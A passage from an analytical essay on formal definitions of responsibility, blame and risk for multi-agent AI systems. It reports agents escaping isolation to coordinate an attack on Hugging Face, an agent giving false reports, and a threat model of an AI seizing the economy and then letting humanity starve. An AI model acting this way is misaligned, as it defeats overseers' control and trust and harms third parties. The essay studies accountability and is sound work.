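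Another repair, which needs no ranking, is for the designer to add a variable for whether the lock blocked a deletion. In (lock, leave), it didn't. If we hold that fixed and imagine that B sends a deletion command, the backup is lost, so B's restraint is a cause by itself. The lock then can't be part of a larger cause, because causes must be minimal. In (lock, delete), the lock did block a deletion, and it remains a cause. These results for the lock match those of the maintenance definition, and a storage system can easily record the extra variable. However, B still gets credit for not deleting the file, and a ranking by normality would remove that credit.

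### Boundaries, and an AI that stops working

The difference between not destroying something and preserving it also matters for a proposal about the safety of advanced AI. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, has suggested that a specification doesn't have to describe everything people value to prevent a catastrophe. Similarly, people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. According to his *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, there is a set of features of possible futures that people can understand and that it is feasible to keep close to their best values, and humanity is very likely to survive if all of them stay there. The best value for each feature is zero, and a negative value indicates a violation.

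Dalrymple's main candidates for these features are the boundaries that separate people from their surroundings. He hopes to describe them with *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once their values are known, make a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. An AI that keeps people's boundaries intact could protect them from violence and pandemics, which come from outside, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Dalrymple accepts this limit because he wants the specification to give humanity more time, not to provide everything people want.

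A critic of the proposal imagines an AI that automates the whole economy and waits until people have lost the ability to run it themselves. The AI then stops maintaining the systems that keep people alive, and humanity dies out. The AI has not crossed anyone's boundary, yet the specification was meant to prevent this outcome.

Von Wright's table shows how this could happen. Before the AI takes over, people grow and distribute their own food, so the supply would remain without the AI, and an AI that does nothing lets it remain. After the takeover, the supply would vanish without the AI, and an AI that does nothing lets it vanish. The AI's inaction is the same in both periods, but its earlier work has moved the food supply to a different row of the table. A rule that only forbids destroying the supply may never apply, because the AI never destroys something that would otherwise have remained.

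The AI is responsible under most of the tests. If nobody else can restart the economy, the AI sees to the loss by stopping, because stopping guarantees the loss and the AI could have carried on. It is also counterfactually responsible if carrying on would have kept people alive. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, its failure to maintain the systems is a cause of the loss. It has no responsibility under Karimian and colleagues' definition, which excludes inaction. If people had even a small chance of restarting enough farms in time, the AI would no longer see to the loss, so the operator would have to rely on the prevention test.

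The hypothesis says only that *some* suitable set of features exists, and a set that allows everyone to starve isn't suitable, so the objection doesn't refute it. The critic does show that boundaries are not enough if "intact" means that the AI never crosses them. If "intact" instead describes the state of the world, the AI would fail whenever a person starved, whatever the cause, because a dead person no longer has a boundary. But it would also fail whenever a person died of cancer, a case Dalrymple expected to leave out.

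A defender of boundaries replies that if an AI agrees to support people and they plan their lives around its promise, stopping is a kind of theft and therefore violates a boundary. The promise in effect changes the baseline by making continued support the normal course of events, so Halpern and Hitchcock's account would treat stopping as a cause of the deaths. This reply works for an AI that made a promise, but an AI could gradually take over the economy without promising anything.

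A specification therefore has to state its baseline. If it compares the AI's conduct with doing nothing from now on, stopping can never be a violation, because it is identical to the baseline. If it compares the present with the world before the AI took over, stopping leaves people much worse off, but after some years nobody can say with confidence what the world would have been like without the AI. It is probably most practical to list in writing the services that the AI must continue until someone else confirms that they have taken them over. Likewise, in the smaller case of the storage system, an operator who retires an old backup script because A now does its work should add the nightly renewal to A's conditions on the same day.

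## Outcomes that several agents produce

Operators mostly look for responsible agents after something has gone wrong, and the tests' results differ most when more than one agent was involved. Two of the profiles in which the backup is lost are examples. In (leave, delete), B deletes the file while A, which could have locked it, does nothing. In (delete, delete), both agents send the delete command at the same moment.

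| Test | (leave, delete) | (delete, delete) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing to it | nobody | A |
| Counterfactual responsibility | A | A |
| Weak passive responsibility | A and B | A |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition, one variable per agent | A and B | A |
| Karimian and colleagues' causes | B | A and B, separately |

In (leave, delete), where A leaves the file and B deletes it, neither action ensured the loss, so neither agent saw to it. Only A could have guaranteed the file's survival. But each agent could have saved the file given what the other did, so the weak passive test and the Halpern–Pearl definition identify both. Karimian and colleagues don't count inaction, so they identify only B.

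In (delete, delete), A could have saved the file by locking it, but the file would have been deleted even if B had refrained from deleting it. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, A's action is therefore a cause by itself, and minimality excludes B's. Karimian and colleagues get a different result because they don't consider the lock. They ask only whether each command was enough to delete the file, and both were.

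B sends the same command in both profiles, but under the Halpern–Pearl definition B is accountable only in the profile where A does nothing. In the other profile, B is not accountable because A could have stopped the command with its lock but did not use it. Giving A a lock as a precaution therefore makes it harder to hold B accountable, unless the model has separate variables for A's deleting and locking.

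Weak passive responsibility and the Halpern–Pearl definition agree in both columns. With one variable per agent and a single step, both depend on whether an agent could have changed the result by changing its own action. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) establishes a more general link by turning a causal model into a game. If a group of agents is an actual cause in the model, the group had a strategy in the game that would have prevented the outcome, as long as the other agents act as the model prescribes. Counterfactual responsibility requires a strategy that works whatever the other agents do, which is why B is not responsible in that sense.

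Most operators would probably want to hold B accountable in the first profile and both agents in the second, and only the definition in the last row gives that result. But under that definition, an agent that stands by is never responsible, even if its job was to step in.

### The poisoned drink

Karimian and colleagues suggest combining the causal test with the weak passive one, and illustrate this with an attempted murder. Two killers can each add half a lethal dose of poison to a drink. A waiter or either killer can serve the drink, and a guard can step in at any time until it is served. The attempt counts as made once someone serves a fully poisoned drink and the guard hasn't intervened.

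Both killers add their poison at the first step, and the waiter serves the drink at the second. The guard does nothing. The second killer had planned to serve the drink at the third step if nobody else had served it by then.

| Group | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| the waiter | yes | no | no |
| the guard | no | yes | no |

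The killers, who poisoned the drink, and the waiter, who served it, are all part of the causal chain. The killers could have prevented the attempt by not adding poison, and the guard could have prevented it by intervening. The waiter couldn't have prevented it, because the second killer would have served the drink one step later. If both kinds of responsibility are required, only the killers are responsible, which is the answer most people would give.

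The same requirement works well when B deletes the backup and A leaves it unlocked. B's command caused the loss, and B could have prevented it given A's inaction. A could also have prevented it but didn't cause it, so B alone is responsible.

### Problems with requiring both

The combined test does worse with (delete, delete). A and B are each causes, but only A could have prevented the loss, so the test again does not count B as responsible. Without the lock, it counts nobody as responsible, even though both agents deleted the file on purpose. Neither agent alone could have saved the file, so neither is passively responsible. The two together could have saved it, but they are not causally responsible as a group, because each command was enough to delete the file and no minimal chain contains both.

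Groups also cause a problem in the murder case. Karimian and colleagues point out that their passive test doesn't require a group to be minimal, so adding members to a passively responsible group always produces another one. Together, the first killer and the waiter could have prevented the attempt, since the killer could have withheld his half of the poison, and both made moves in the same causal chain. The pair therefore passes the combined test, although the waiter alone fails it. An accountability rule has to keep only the smallest groups that pass, which here are the two killers, each taken alone.

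The waiter's acquittal also rests on the wrong fact. If the second killer had not planned to serve the drink himself, the waiter could have prevented the attempt by leaving the drink on the tray, and she would have been responsible on both counts, even though her own conduct would have been the same. She ought to be cleared because she didn't know about the poison, but the model can't represent this because every agent in it sees the full state and all earlier moves. Karimian and colleagues leave knowledge to future work.

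It seems right to clear a passer-by who could have intervened, but not a guard whose job was to watch the drink. Karimian and colleagues suggest that responsibility could depend on obligations, so that a daycare worker would bear more responsibility for a muddy child than other bystanders would. Until someone works this out, a specification can use the combined test for all agents and add the prevention test for any agent with a duty to protect something. In the backup example, A would then be responsible for leaving the file unlocked only if the operator had told it to guard the file.

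### When nobody is responsible

A *responsibility gap* exists when a statement is true, it could have been false, and no agent is responsible for it. Whether there is a gap depends on the test of responsibility. If A leaves the backup alone and B deletes it, there is a gap under the seeing-to-it test but not under the counterfactual test.

Shi proves that two agents who take turns never leave a responsibility gap if we count both of these forms of responsibility. For any result that could have failed to occur, one agent made the move that removed the last possibility of avoiding it. If that agent could have forced the result at every point along the way, it is responsible for seeing to it. Otherwise, at some point it couldn't force the result. When there are only two agents, no chance events, and every move is visible, the other agent could have forced the opposite result from that point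 and is therefore counterfactually responsible.

The argument fails with three agents, as in the clemency case. In December 2014, a bill in the Montana House of Representatives proposed to let the Governor free Barry Beach whatever the Board decided. If we treat the Legislature as an agent that moves first, it can approve the bill, which leaves the decision to the Governor, or reject it, which keeps the old procedure.

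Suppose the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board then denies the petition. Nobody is responsible for keeping Beach in prison:

- The Legislature could not have freed him, because the Governor might have refused clemency even with the new power.
- The Board could not have freed him either, for the same reason. It made the decisive move, but it could not have guaranteed his imprisonment at the start, when the bill might still have passed.
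- The Governor never had a chance to act, and could have freed him only with the help of the Legislature or the Board.

If there had been no bill, the same decision would have made the Board responsible for seeing to his imprisonment. A failed proposal is enough to remove the Board's responsibility.

Shi asks who is responsible for the gap. The Legislature could have avoided it by approving the bill, since the Governor would then have been responsible if Beach had stayed in prison. The Board could have avoided it by recommending clemency, which would also have left the decision to the Governor. Both therefore have *higher-order responsibility*, meaning that they are counterfactually responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible.

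If nobody is responsible for a gap either, there is a second-order gap, and the same question arises for that gap. Shi proves that a game with *n* possible outcomes has no gap of order *n* − 1 or higher, so the process always ends. At each order, somebody could have avoided the remaining gap in at least one of the outcomes where it occurs, so the set of such outcomes shrinks until it is empty. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives a bound based on the number of agents instead, with no gap of order *d* when there are at most *d* agents.

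Higher-order responsibility helps find faults in an organisation. Shi suggests that a first-order gap often means managers assigned tasks without making anyone accountable for them, and that a second-order gap often means the leadership never properly defined the managers' roles. An operator who finds a gap among agents can likewise ask who gave them their access.

But being responsible for a gap, the lack of a responsible party, is different from being responsible for the loss. The Board turned down the petition, so holding it responsible only for the gap is strangely indirect. The agent responsible for the gap may also be one that nobody can hold to account. If the model represents a disk failure as a move by chance, for example, chance may be the only "agent" that could have avoided the gap.

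The theorem also assumes that agents move one at a time and see every earlier move. Suppose two agents each save a file to one of two slots, at the same time and without communicating. If they choose the same slot, one file overwrites the other. Neither agent guaranteed the collision, and neither could have been sure of avoiding it. Each collision is therefore a gap, which neither agent could have been sure of avoiding either. The same reasoning applies at every higher order, so higher-order responsibility never closes the gap. Weak passive responsibility does close it, because either agent could have avoided the collision by choosing the other slot, given what its partner did. Shi leaves games with hidden moves to future work.

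Some responsibility gaps are a sign of good design. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), the President must authorise a nuclear strike and the officers must then turn their keys. If the President doesn't authorise it, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the absence of a strike, because the procedure is designed to stop anyone from launching one alone. Similarly, an operator should want a storage system to delete a backup only when two agents confirm. Both agents are then counterfactually responsible if the backup is deleted, although neither is if it survives.

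The absence of a gap also does not mean that the right agent is responsible. When B deletes the backup and A leaves it unlocked, counterfactual responsibility leaves no gap, but only A is responsible under this definition.

### Smallest groups and shares

Another way to avoid gaps is to assign responsibility to groups first and then divide it among their members. Karimian and colleagues take only the first step. They say the second would require solving puzzles such as the bystander effect, in which people fail to help because others could. Baier, Funke and Majumdar propose a way to take both steps in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021).

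They define three kinds of responsibility for a group:

- A group is *forward responsible* for an outcome if its members could have agreed on a strategy that was certain to avoid it, whatever everyone else did.
- It is *strategically backward responsible* if, at some point in the actual course of events, it could have made sure of avoiding the outcome, given what its members knew.
- It is *causally backward responsible* if it could have avoided the outcome while everyone else kept to their actual strategies.

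In each case the group must be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it has the same power. Baier and colleagues prove that causal backward responsibility corresponds exactly to the but-for test, for groups as well as individuals.

To divide the responsibility, they use the *Shapley value* from cooperative game theory. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, attribute its appeal partly to its being the only rule that satisfies a fairly simple set of axioms. The agents are added to a group one at a time, and an agent's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which its arrival first gives the group the power to avoid the outcome.

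Suppose a storage system deletes a backup if agents C and D both confirm the deletion, or if agent E orders it. All three act, and the system deletes the backup. E couldn't have prevented the deletion alone, because C and D had confirmed it, and C and D couldn't have prevented it without E. The smallest groups that could have prevented it are C with E, and D with E.

| Order of arrival | Agent that completes a group |
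|---|---|
| C, D, E | E |
| C, E, D | E |
| D, C, E | E |
| D, E, C | E |
| E, C, D | C |
| E, D, C | D |

E completes a group in four of the six orders, so E's share is 2/3, while C and D each get 1/6. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 for all three, because the smallest group that each agent belongs to has two members. The Shapley value is higher for E because E belongs to both groups. Baier and colleagues obtain the same shares in an example where two prison guards must act together to kill a prisoner and a third can do it alone.

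The shares add up to 1, leaving no gap, whenever all the agents together could have avoided the outcome. When two agents without a lock delete the same file, the case that defeated the combined test, each gets 1/2. But because the total is fixed, each share shrinks as the number of interchangeable participants grows. In an election that a candidate loses by 4 votes to 7, any two of the seven opponents could have reversed the result by switching. The seven are interchangeable, so each has a share of 1/7. (Baier and colleagues' paper gives 1/4, but seven shares of 1/4 would add up to more than 1.) Baier and colleagues warn against comparing shares across different models, so an operator can't conclude that an agent with 1/7 in one incident behaved better than an agent with 1/2 in another.

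The causal shares depend on how each agent would have reacted to the others. In another of their examples, a road accident has three victims, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each bystander can help one victim, but only the first does. If the other three would not have helped whatever the others did, any two of them could have saved the remaining victims, and each has a share of 1/3. Now suppose the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third could then have saved both victims by setting an example, and gets 2/3, while the second and fourth get 1/6 each, even though everyone acts the same way in both versions. One can only guess how human bystanders would have reacted, but an operator may be able to rerun an AI agent from the same point and see how often it would have followed another's lead.

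Baier and colleagues disagree with Halpern about preemption. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, the Halpern–Pearl definition makes Suzy's throw the only cause, because Billy's rock missed. Baier and colleagues treat the two children alike, because nobody decided that Billy's rock would miss. They compare the case to two assassins who fire at the same moment without knowing of each other. Physics may determine whose bullet arrives first, but we would hold both assassins responsible. This is persuasive for two agents whose commands reach a disk a few milliseconds apart, since the order depends on the network and not on anything the agents chose.

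Splitting responsibility equally is less persuasive when the agents act further apart in time. Suppose A deletes the file on Monday and B, which would have deleted it anyway, sends its command on Friday. If the outcome is that the file is gone by the weekend, neither agent could have saved it alone, so each has a share of 1/2. B's command halves A's responsibility even though the file was already gone. The operator can avoid this by asking who is responsible for the file being gone on *Tuesday*, which gives A the whole share. The description of the outcome therefore has to include the time of the loss.

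Baier and colleagues also model chance, as a player called Nature that moves at random. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has the whole causal share. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also assigns responsibility to individual agents in systems with chance, and it criticises a different probabilistic approach for not guaranteeing a fair division.

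### Hundreds of agents

These problems grow with the number of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

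It is unclear how many of the 700 agents the attack needed, so the table illustrates how the verdicts change with that number and is not a finding about the incident. It assumes that all 700 contributed equally, that each agent's only alternative was to abstain, and that fewer than 700 would have been enough.

| Agents that would have been enough | Individuals who pass the but-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Size of groups that pass the combined test |
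|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | all 700 | 1 | 1/700 | 1 to 700 |
| 600 | none | 1/101 | 1/700 | 101 to 600 |
| 350 | none | 1/351 | 1/700 | none |

If the attack needed all 700 agents, any one of them could have stopped it by abstaining. If 600 were enough, no single abstention would have changed the result, so no individual agent passes the but-for test. Stopping the attack would then have taken 101 abstentions, which makes each agent's degree of responsibility 1/101.

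Under the combined test, a group must be large enough to have prevented the attack and small enough to fit into one minimal chain. If the attack needs 600 agents, groups of 101 to 600 qualify. If it needs 350, a group must have at least 351 agents to have prevented it and at most 350 to fit into a chain, so no group qualifies. In general, no group qualifies once half of the participants would have been enough for the attack. Adding spare agents therefore makes it easier for all of the participants to escape responsibility, which is the opposite of what an operator wants.

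The Shapley share is 1/700 in every row. It treats the participants equally but is too small to be a very useful measure of what any of them did. Karimian and colleagues' causal test, used alone, is more useful. However many agents were needed, each of the 700 belongs to some minimal set that would have been enough to produce the outcome, so each is causally responsible. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out contributed nothing, so they are not responsible.

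That division changes if the agents had more options than joining or abstaining. If a single message to a human supervisor would have stopped the attack, any agent able to send one could have prevented it, including those that never joined. Far more agents then meet the prevention test than the causal test, and the operator has to decide whether reporting was part of their job.

An operator can avoid much of the work of calculating each agent's contribution to a result by writing the condition about conduct instead. Each participant in an attack individually breaks the condition "No agent may take part in an attack", whether or not its help was necessary. Responsibility for the result can then go to whoever could have prevented it by restricting the agents' access, as in Shi's suggestion that the designers of autonomous agents may bear higher-order responsibility for what the agents do.

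## What the agent knew, and risks that did not materialise

The waiter in the poisoning case served the drink without knowing what was in it. None of the three tests depends on what the agent knows, so each can give the wrong result when an agent lacks information. Suppose the operator protects A's lock with a four-digit code, 4719, and doesn't tell A what it is. If B deletes the backup while A does nothing, A is counterfactually responsible for the loss because entering 4719 would have locked the file, even though A could only have guessed the code. If A guesses 4719, it sees to the backup's survival, though only by luck. Under the causal test, if someone replaces the program A uses to list files with one that deletes them, A causes the loss the next time it tries to list the files.

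### Knowing which action works

In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) illustrate the missing clause with the example of a safe. Someone may know that the right password opens it without knowing which password is right.

A strategy is *uniform* if it selects the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. In the backup example, A cannot tell apart 10,000 states, one for each possible code. "Enter the correct code" would save the backup in every state, but it isn't uniform because it requires a different action in each. "Enter 4719" is uniform but works in only one state. An agent knows how to prevent a result only if it has a uniform strategy that works in every state it considers possible.

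Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, add what the agent knew to the prevention test. They define an agent as *blamable* for φ if φ is true and the agent had an action that would have made φ false, whatever the others did, in every initial state that the agent couldn't distinguish from the real one.

In their example, a truck's brakes fail as it approaches an intersection. The driver of an approaching car sees the truck's warning lights. She can avoid a collision by slowing down if the truck is going fast, or by accelerating if it is going more slowly. She can't judge its speed. She slows down, and the vehicles collide. Accelerating would have prevented the collision, but neither action works at both speeds, so she is not blamable. Now suppose the car drives itself and receives the truck's exact speed by radio. It can tell which action would avoid a collision, so it is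 blamable if it slows down and the vehicles collide. The only difference between the two cases is the radio message, which an auditor can look up.

The definition concerns what the agent knew before it acted. It doesn't require the agent to know that the result occurred, so a murderer is blamable even if he never learns that the victim died. Naumov and Tao also prove that if an agent is blamable for φ, it knew in advance that it would be blamable if φ came true. This is useful in a specification because no agent is blamed unexpectedly.

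Whether agents are blamable can depend on how one describes the result. Ramírez Abarca discusses a puzzle in which miners are trapped in one of two shafts and a flood is coming. Everyone lives if the rescuers block the right shaft, everyone dies if they block the wrong one, and one miner drowns if they block neither. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, so they have no uniform strategy (one that works in either case) for saving everyone. They therefore aren't blamable if they block neither shaft and one miner drowns. But leaving both shafts open is a uniform strategy for preventing the death of *all* the miners, so they are blamable for that result if they block the wrong shaft.

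For groups, a specification has to define whose knowledge counts. Suppose A knows the first two digits of the code and another agent knows the last two. Naumov and Tao pool the members' knowledge, so the two agents together are blamable for leaving the backup unlocked. Gladyshev and colleagues consider pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame and require every member to know that the group's strategy works, which clears both agents. Pooling seems fair only if the agents had a way to share what they knew and a reason to do so.

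An agent may also know how *somebody else* could prevent a harm. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) studies this case, using the killing of a woman named Tatiana. Her parents could probably have protected her but didn't know she was in danger. Her killer's therapist knew and told the campus police, but nobody warned the family. Similarly, if an agent that took no part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face knew about it and knew how a human supervisor could stop it, the agent would be responsible in this second-order sense for keeping quiet.

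### Acting knowingly and intentionally

Jan Broersen distinguishes three categories of responsibility. *Causal* responsibility concerns who brought about the result, *informational* responsibility concerns whether that agent acted knowingly, and *motivational* responsibility concerns whether it acted intentionally. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) expresses each category in an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions.

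| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [A]φ | φ ∧ ¬[A]¬φ |
| Informational | K[A]φ | φ ∧ K¬[A]¬φ |
| Motivational | I[A]φ | φ ∧ I¬[A]¬φ |

Here [A] is the simple stit operator without the negative condition, K means "A knows that" and I means "A intends that". The formula K[A]φ, "A knows that A sees to it that φ", is true if A sees to it that φ in every situation that A can't distinguish from the actual one. If φ is "the backup survives" and A guesses the code correctly, [A]φ is true but K[A]φ is false, because 4719 would have failed in the other 9,999 states.

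The passive causal formula is too weak to use as it stands, because it makes every agent passively responsible for everything that is true. If φ is true, A cannot have guaranteed its opposite, so the second half of the formula follows from the first. Ramírez Abarca's later book-length treatment also requires that the agent could have prevented φ and, for the informational form, that it *knew* it could have. Even this wording doesn't clear A when A lacks the code, since A knows that some code would work. To clear A, the clause has to require a uniform strategy.

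To represent intentions, the model also gives each agent a collection of sets of situations. The agent intends φ if φ is true in every situation in one of these sets. Any two non-empty sets in the collection must overlap, so an agent can't intend both φ and its negation.

These distinctions produce a scale of blame for an agent that fails to do what it ought to do. Ramírez Abarca illustrates this with a driver who doesn't stop for children crossing the road. Blame is highest if the driver sees the children and means to keep going. It is lower if he keeps going knowingly but unwillingly, because a terrorist in the car is threatening his family. It is lowest if a hacker has swapped the brake and the accelerator, so that the driver speeds up while trying to stop. The fourth possibility, failing intentionally but unknowingly, ranks between the last two. Broersen derived his categories from the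 levels of guilt in American criminal law, where a person may act purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, or may be strictly liable whatever his state of mind.

When an agent learned something also matters. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) separates know-how from three other kinds of knowledge: what an agent knows before it chooses, after it chooses but before the others' choices are revealed, and after all the choices are revealed. If a warning reached A a second after A sent a command, what A learned from it belongs to the last kind and shouldn't count against A.

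### Foreseeing the result

Parker and colleagues use a different knowledge clause. An agent has *agentive* responsibility if it was causally responsible and knew that its actions would, or in some cases might, lead to the result. They judge this at the point where the agent has chosen its own plan but doesn't know what the other agents will do.

For active responsibility, the clause requires the agent's plan to guarantee the result from every starting state the agent considers possible. In their example, a vehicle reaches a junction without knowing whether a second vehicle has already crossed. If the first vehicle waits throughout, it guarantees that it will not cross, so it has agentive active responsibility for not crossing. If both vehicles drive forward and collide, neither guaranteed the collision, but each is passively responsible because it could have waited.

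For passive responsibility, the agent only has to have considered the result possible. In Parker and colleagues' model, every agent considers whatever actually happens possible, because it knows what all the agents are able to do, treats every plan the others might follow as possible, and includes the true starting state among those it considers possible. Agentive passive responsibility therefore coincides with the ordinary, causal kind. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to require that the result was "reasonably likely" from the agent's point of view, but their model has no probabilities.

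The two notions no longer agree in ordinary systems, where agents don't know everything their tools can do. If someone has replaced A's file-listing program, A doesn't consider the loss of the backup a possible result of listing files, so A would not be responsible under a foresight clause.

Foreseeing a harm is also different from knowing how to avoid it. The driver who met the truck foresaw the collision, and accelerating would have prevented it, so she is passively responsible under Parker and colleagues' definition, even in its agentive form. She is not responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition, which requires that she knew how to prevent the collision. Their requirement is better for assigning blame, because she could not have worked out what to do. The foresight clause is more useful for deciding who should have stopped to ask for information.

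### Risks and the usual test

The tests so far apply only to results that occurred. But the law also punishes people for reckless driving or for leaving a gun where a child can reach it, even if nobody gets hurt. Gladyshev and colleagues extend responsibility to such cases and give two examples.

In the first example, an AI health adviser chooses a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying without one. Treatments A, B and C reduce this to 55%, 30% and 10%. No treatment is certain to prevent death, so if the patient dies, nobody is responsible under the usual prevention test, even if the adviser chose A. About 45 more patients per 100 would die with A than with C.

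The second example is a self-driving car on a highway. If it keeps its speed, the risk of an accident stays at 0.001%. Speeding up raises the risk to 0.005%, and stopping in a parking lot reduces it to zero. Under the usual test, a car that keeps its speed and has an accident is to blame, because it could have stopped, but a car that speeds up and has no accident is not.

One remedy, which the same researchers proposed in 2023, is a fixed threshold. The car is responsible if the risk exceeds the threshold and it knew of an action that would have kept the risk within it. With a threshold of 0.001%, this condemns only speeding up, and with a threshold of 0.005%, it condemns nothing. Gladyshev and colleagues now consider this too limited, since laws on endangerment usually don't state a probability. They add two notions that compare risks. For a single agent, the first, *not choosing the safest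 option*, is

∃r ( Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y ∃δ K[δ] Pr(φ) < r )

where φ is the harm, Pr(φ) is its probability, Y means "one step ago" and [δ] means "after action δ, whatever the others do". In words, the risk is now at least r, and one step ago the agent knew of an action that would have brought it below r. The second notion, *increasing the risk*, is

∃r ( Pr(φ) > r ∧ Y ( Pr(φ) = r ∧ ∃δ K[δ] Pr(φ) ≤ r ) )

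which means that the risk was r one step ago, is now higher, and the agent knew of an action that would not have raised it. For a group, every member must know that the action works, and no smaller group can have had such an action.

| Choice | Risk before | Risk after | Not the safest option | Increased the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 55% | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 60% | 30% | yes | no |
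| Treatment C | 60% | 10% | no | no |
| Keep speed | 0.001% | 0.001% | yes | no |
| Speed up | 0.001% | 0.005% | yes | yes |
| Stop | 0.001% | 0% | no | no |

These verdicts are the same whether or not the harm occurs. The first notion suits the health adviser, since a doctor who picks the worst of three treatments shouldn't escape blame just because the patient was already very ill. It doesn't suit the car, which could avoid blame only by staying parked. Gladyshev and colleagues don't choose between the two notions, and they regard the logic itself as their main contribution.

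### The present state as a baseline

The baseline in the second notion is the risk in the present state, given by the clause Pr(φ) = r, rather than the risk if the agent did nothing. If A fails to renew the backup that expires each night, the risk of loss rises from zero to certainty. A could have prevented this, so A has increased the risk by doing nothing. A rule about increasing risk can therefore cover an agent whose job is to keep something going.

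A drawback is that the baseline moves. A car that speeds up increases the risk to 0.005%, but that becomes the present risk at the next step, so the car can keep its new speed indefinitely without increasing the risk further. Gladyshev and colleagues also mention definitions that tolerate an excess risk below some amount. If a designer allowed such a margin for each increase, an agent could raise the risk by slightly less than that amount at every step. Another drawback is that nobody is responsible under this notion when every option increases the risk, even if the agent picks the worst one, whereas the agent would still be responsible under the safest-option notion.

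Both notions count only risks that come from chance. The model calculates the probability of harm after all the agents have acted, so if A leaves the backup unlocked and B doesn't touch it, the risk of loss is zero and A has done nothing wrong. To treat an unlocked backup as a risk, the designer has to model B as a chance event that deletes the backup on, say, 1% of nights. Locking the backup is then the safest option, and leaving it unlocked for another night is like keeping the car at its present speed.

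Gladyshev and colleagues prove that their logic has a complete set of axioms, meaning that every formula true in all their models has a proof. They also show that a computer can always decide whether a formula is satisfiable and can check a formula against a given model in polynomial time. To get these results, they assume a finite list of possible probabilities, so they can replace "there is a probability r" with a finite series of alternatives. They compare this list to risk categories such as "low, medium, high". But the categories have to be fine enough. If 0.001% and 0.005% both count as "low", the car that speeds up does not count as increasing the risk.

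*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* gives a more detailed, graded measure of responsibility. In one example, two cars approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. If they brake, the first has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. Neither brakes, so a crash is certain, but the chance would have been 12% if both had braked. The cars share responsibility for the difference of 0.88. The Shapley value gives 0.64 to the first and 0.24 to the second, because braking would have been more effective for the first. By the same measure, an adviser that chose treatment A would have a responsibility of 0.45. The measure does not take knowledge into account, so a car that could not have known about the snow would get the same share.

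### Evidence about a language-model agent

In the models above, the designer specifies what each agent knows. The operator of an agent built on a language model has to infer this from records and behaviour, and some clauses are much easier to apply than others.

The uniform-strategy requirement is easiest to apply when it clears an agent. A language model cannot distinguish two situations that give it the same text. If the lock's code appeared nowhere in A's input or training data, and A couldn't look it up, A didn't know how to lock the file. A complete log of the agent's input and tools can therefore help clear it.

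The code's presence in A's information is weaker evidence for blame, because the code may have been in line 9,000 of a file that A opened and had no effect on what A did. The formal definition also counts every logical consequence of an agent's information as something it knows, so an agent that received an encrypted code and the key would "know" the code. An operator can get better evidence by rerunning the agent from the same point with a different code in the file and checking whether A enters the new code, which would show that A was using the information.

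Informational responsibility is testable in much the same way, but motivational responsibility lacks good evidence. No log contains the sets of situations that define an intention in the stit model. The agent's own explanation is unreliable, as GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports showed. If an agent finds a new way to delete a file each time one is blocked, its behaviour suggests an aim, but the formal clause requires more than that. Ramírez Abarca counts computer programs and robots as possible agents but assumes that mental states accompany what agents do, which is disputed for language models.

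An accountability rule may be more practical if it borrows the legal standard of negligence, which is based on what a reasonable person would have been aware of. An operator could give the same input to several other agents and see how many notice the danger. If nearly all of them do, the first agent should have noticed it too, regardless of its internal state.

The clauses on risk need probabilities, which take more test runs to measure when the harm is rarer. A few hundred runs are enough to show that an agent loses files 10% of the time rather than 55%. Telling the car's two risks apart takes far more, because even in 300,000 trips one would expect only about 3 accidents at the lower risk and 15 at the higher one. For rare and serious harms, an operator will usually have to rely on estimates. The agent must also have known that a safer option existed. The operator can create evidence of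 this in advance by stating each command's risk category in the agent's instructions, so that the log records that the agent received it.

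## Turning the test into a permission and checking it

An operator who tells an agent how risky each command is must also tell it which commands it may use. In the river example, the large factory may discharge 40 grams a day if its discharge has to ensure that the fish survive, and 100 grams if it only has to leave their survival possible. These are two of the four kinds of permission that Shi defines. The other two concern whether an agent has any permitted way to bring about a result.

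### Four kinds of permission

For an agent A and a statement φ about the next state, the permissions are:

| Permission | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak permission to ensure | WE(A, φ) | A has a permitted action that ensures φ |
| Weak permission to admit | WA(A, φ) | A has a permitted action that admits of φ |
| Strong permission to ensure | SE(A, φ) | every action of A that ensures φ is permitted |
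| Strong permission to admit | SA(A, φ) | every action of A that admits of φ is permitted |

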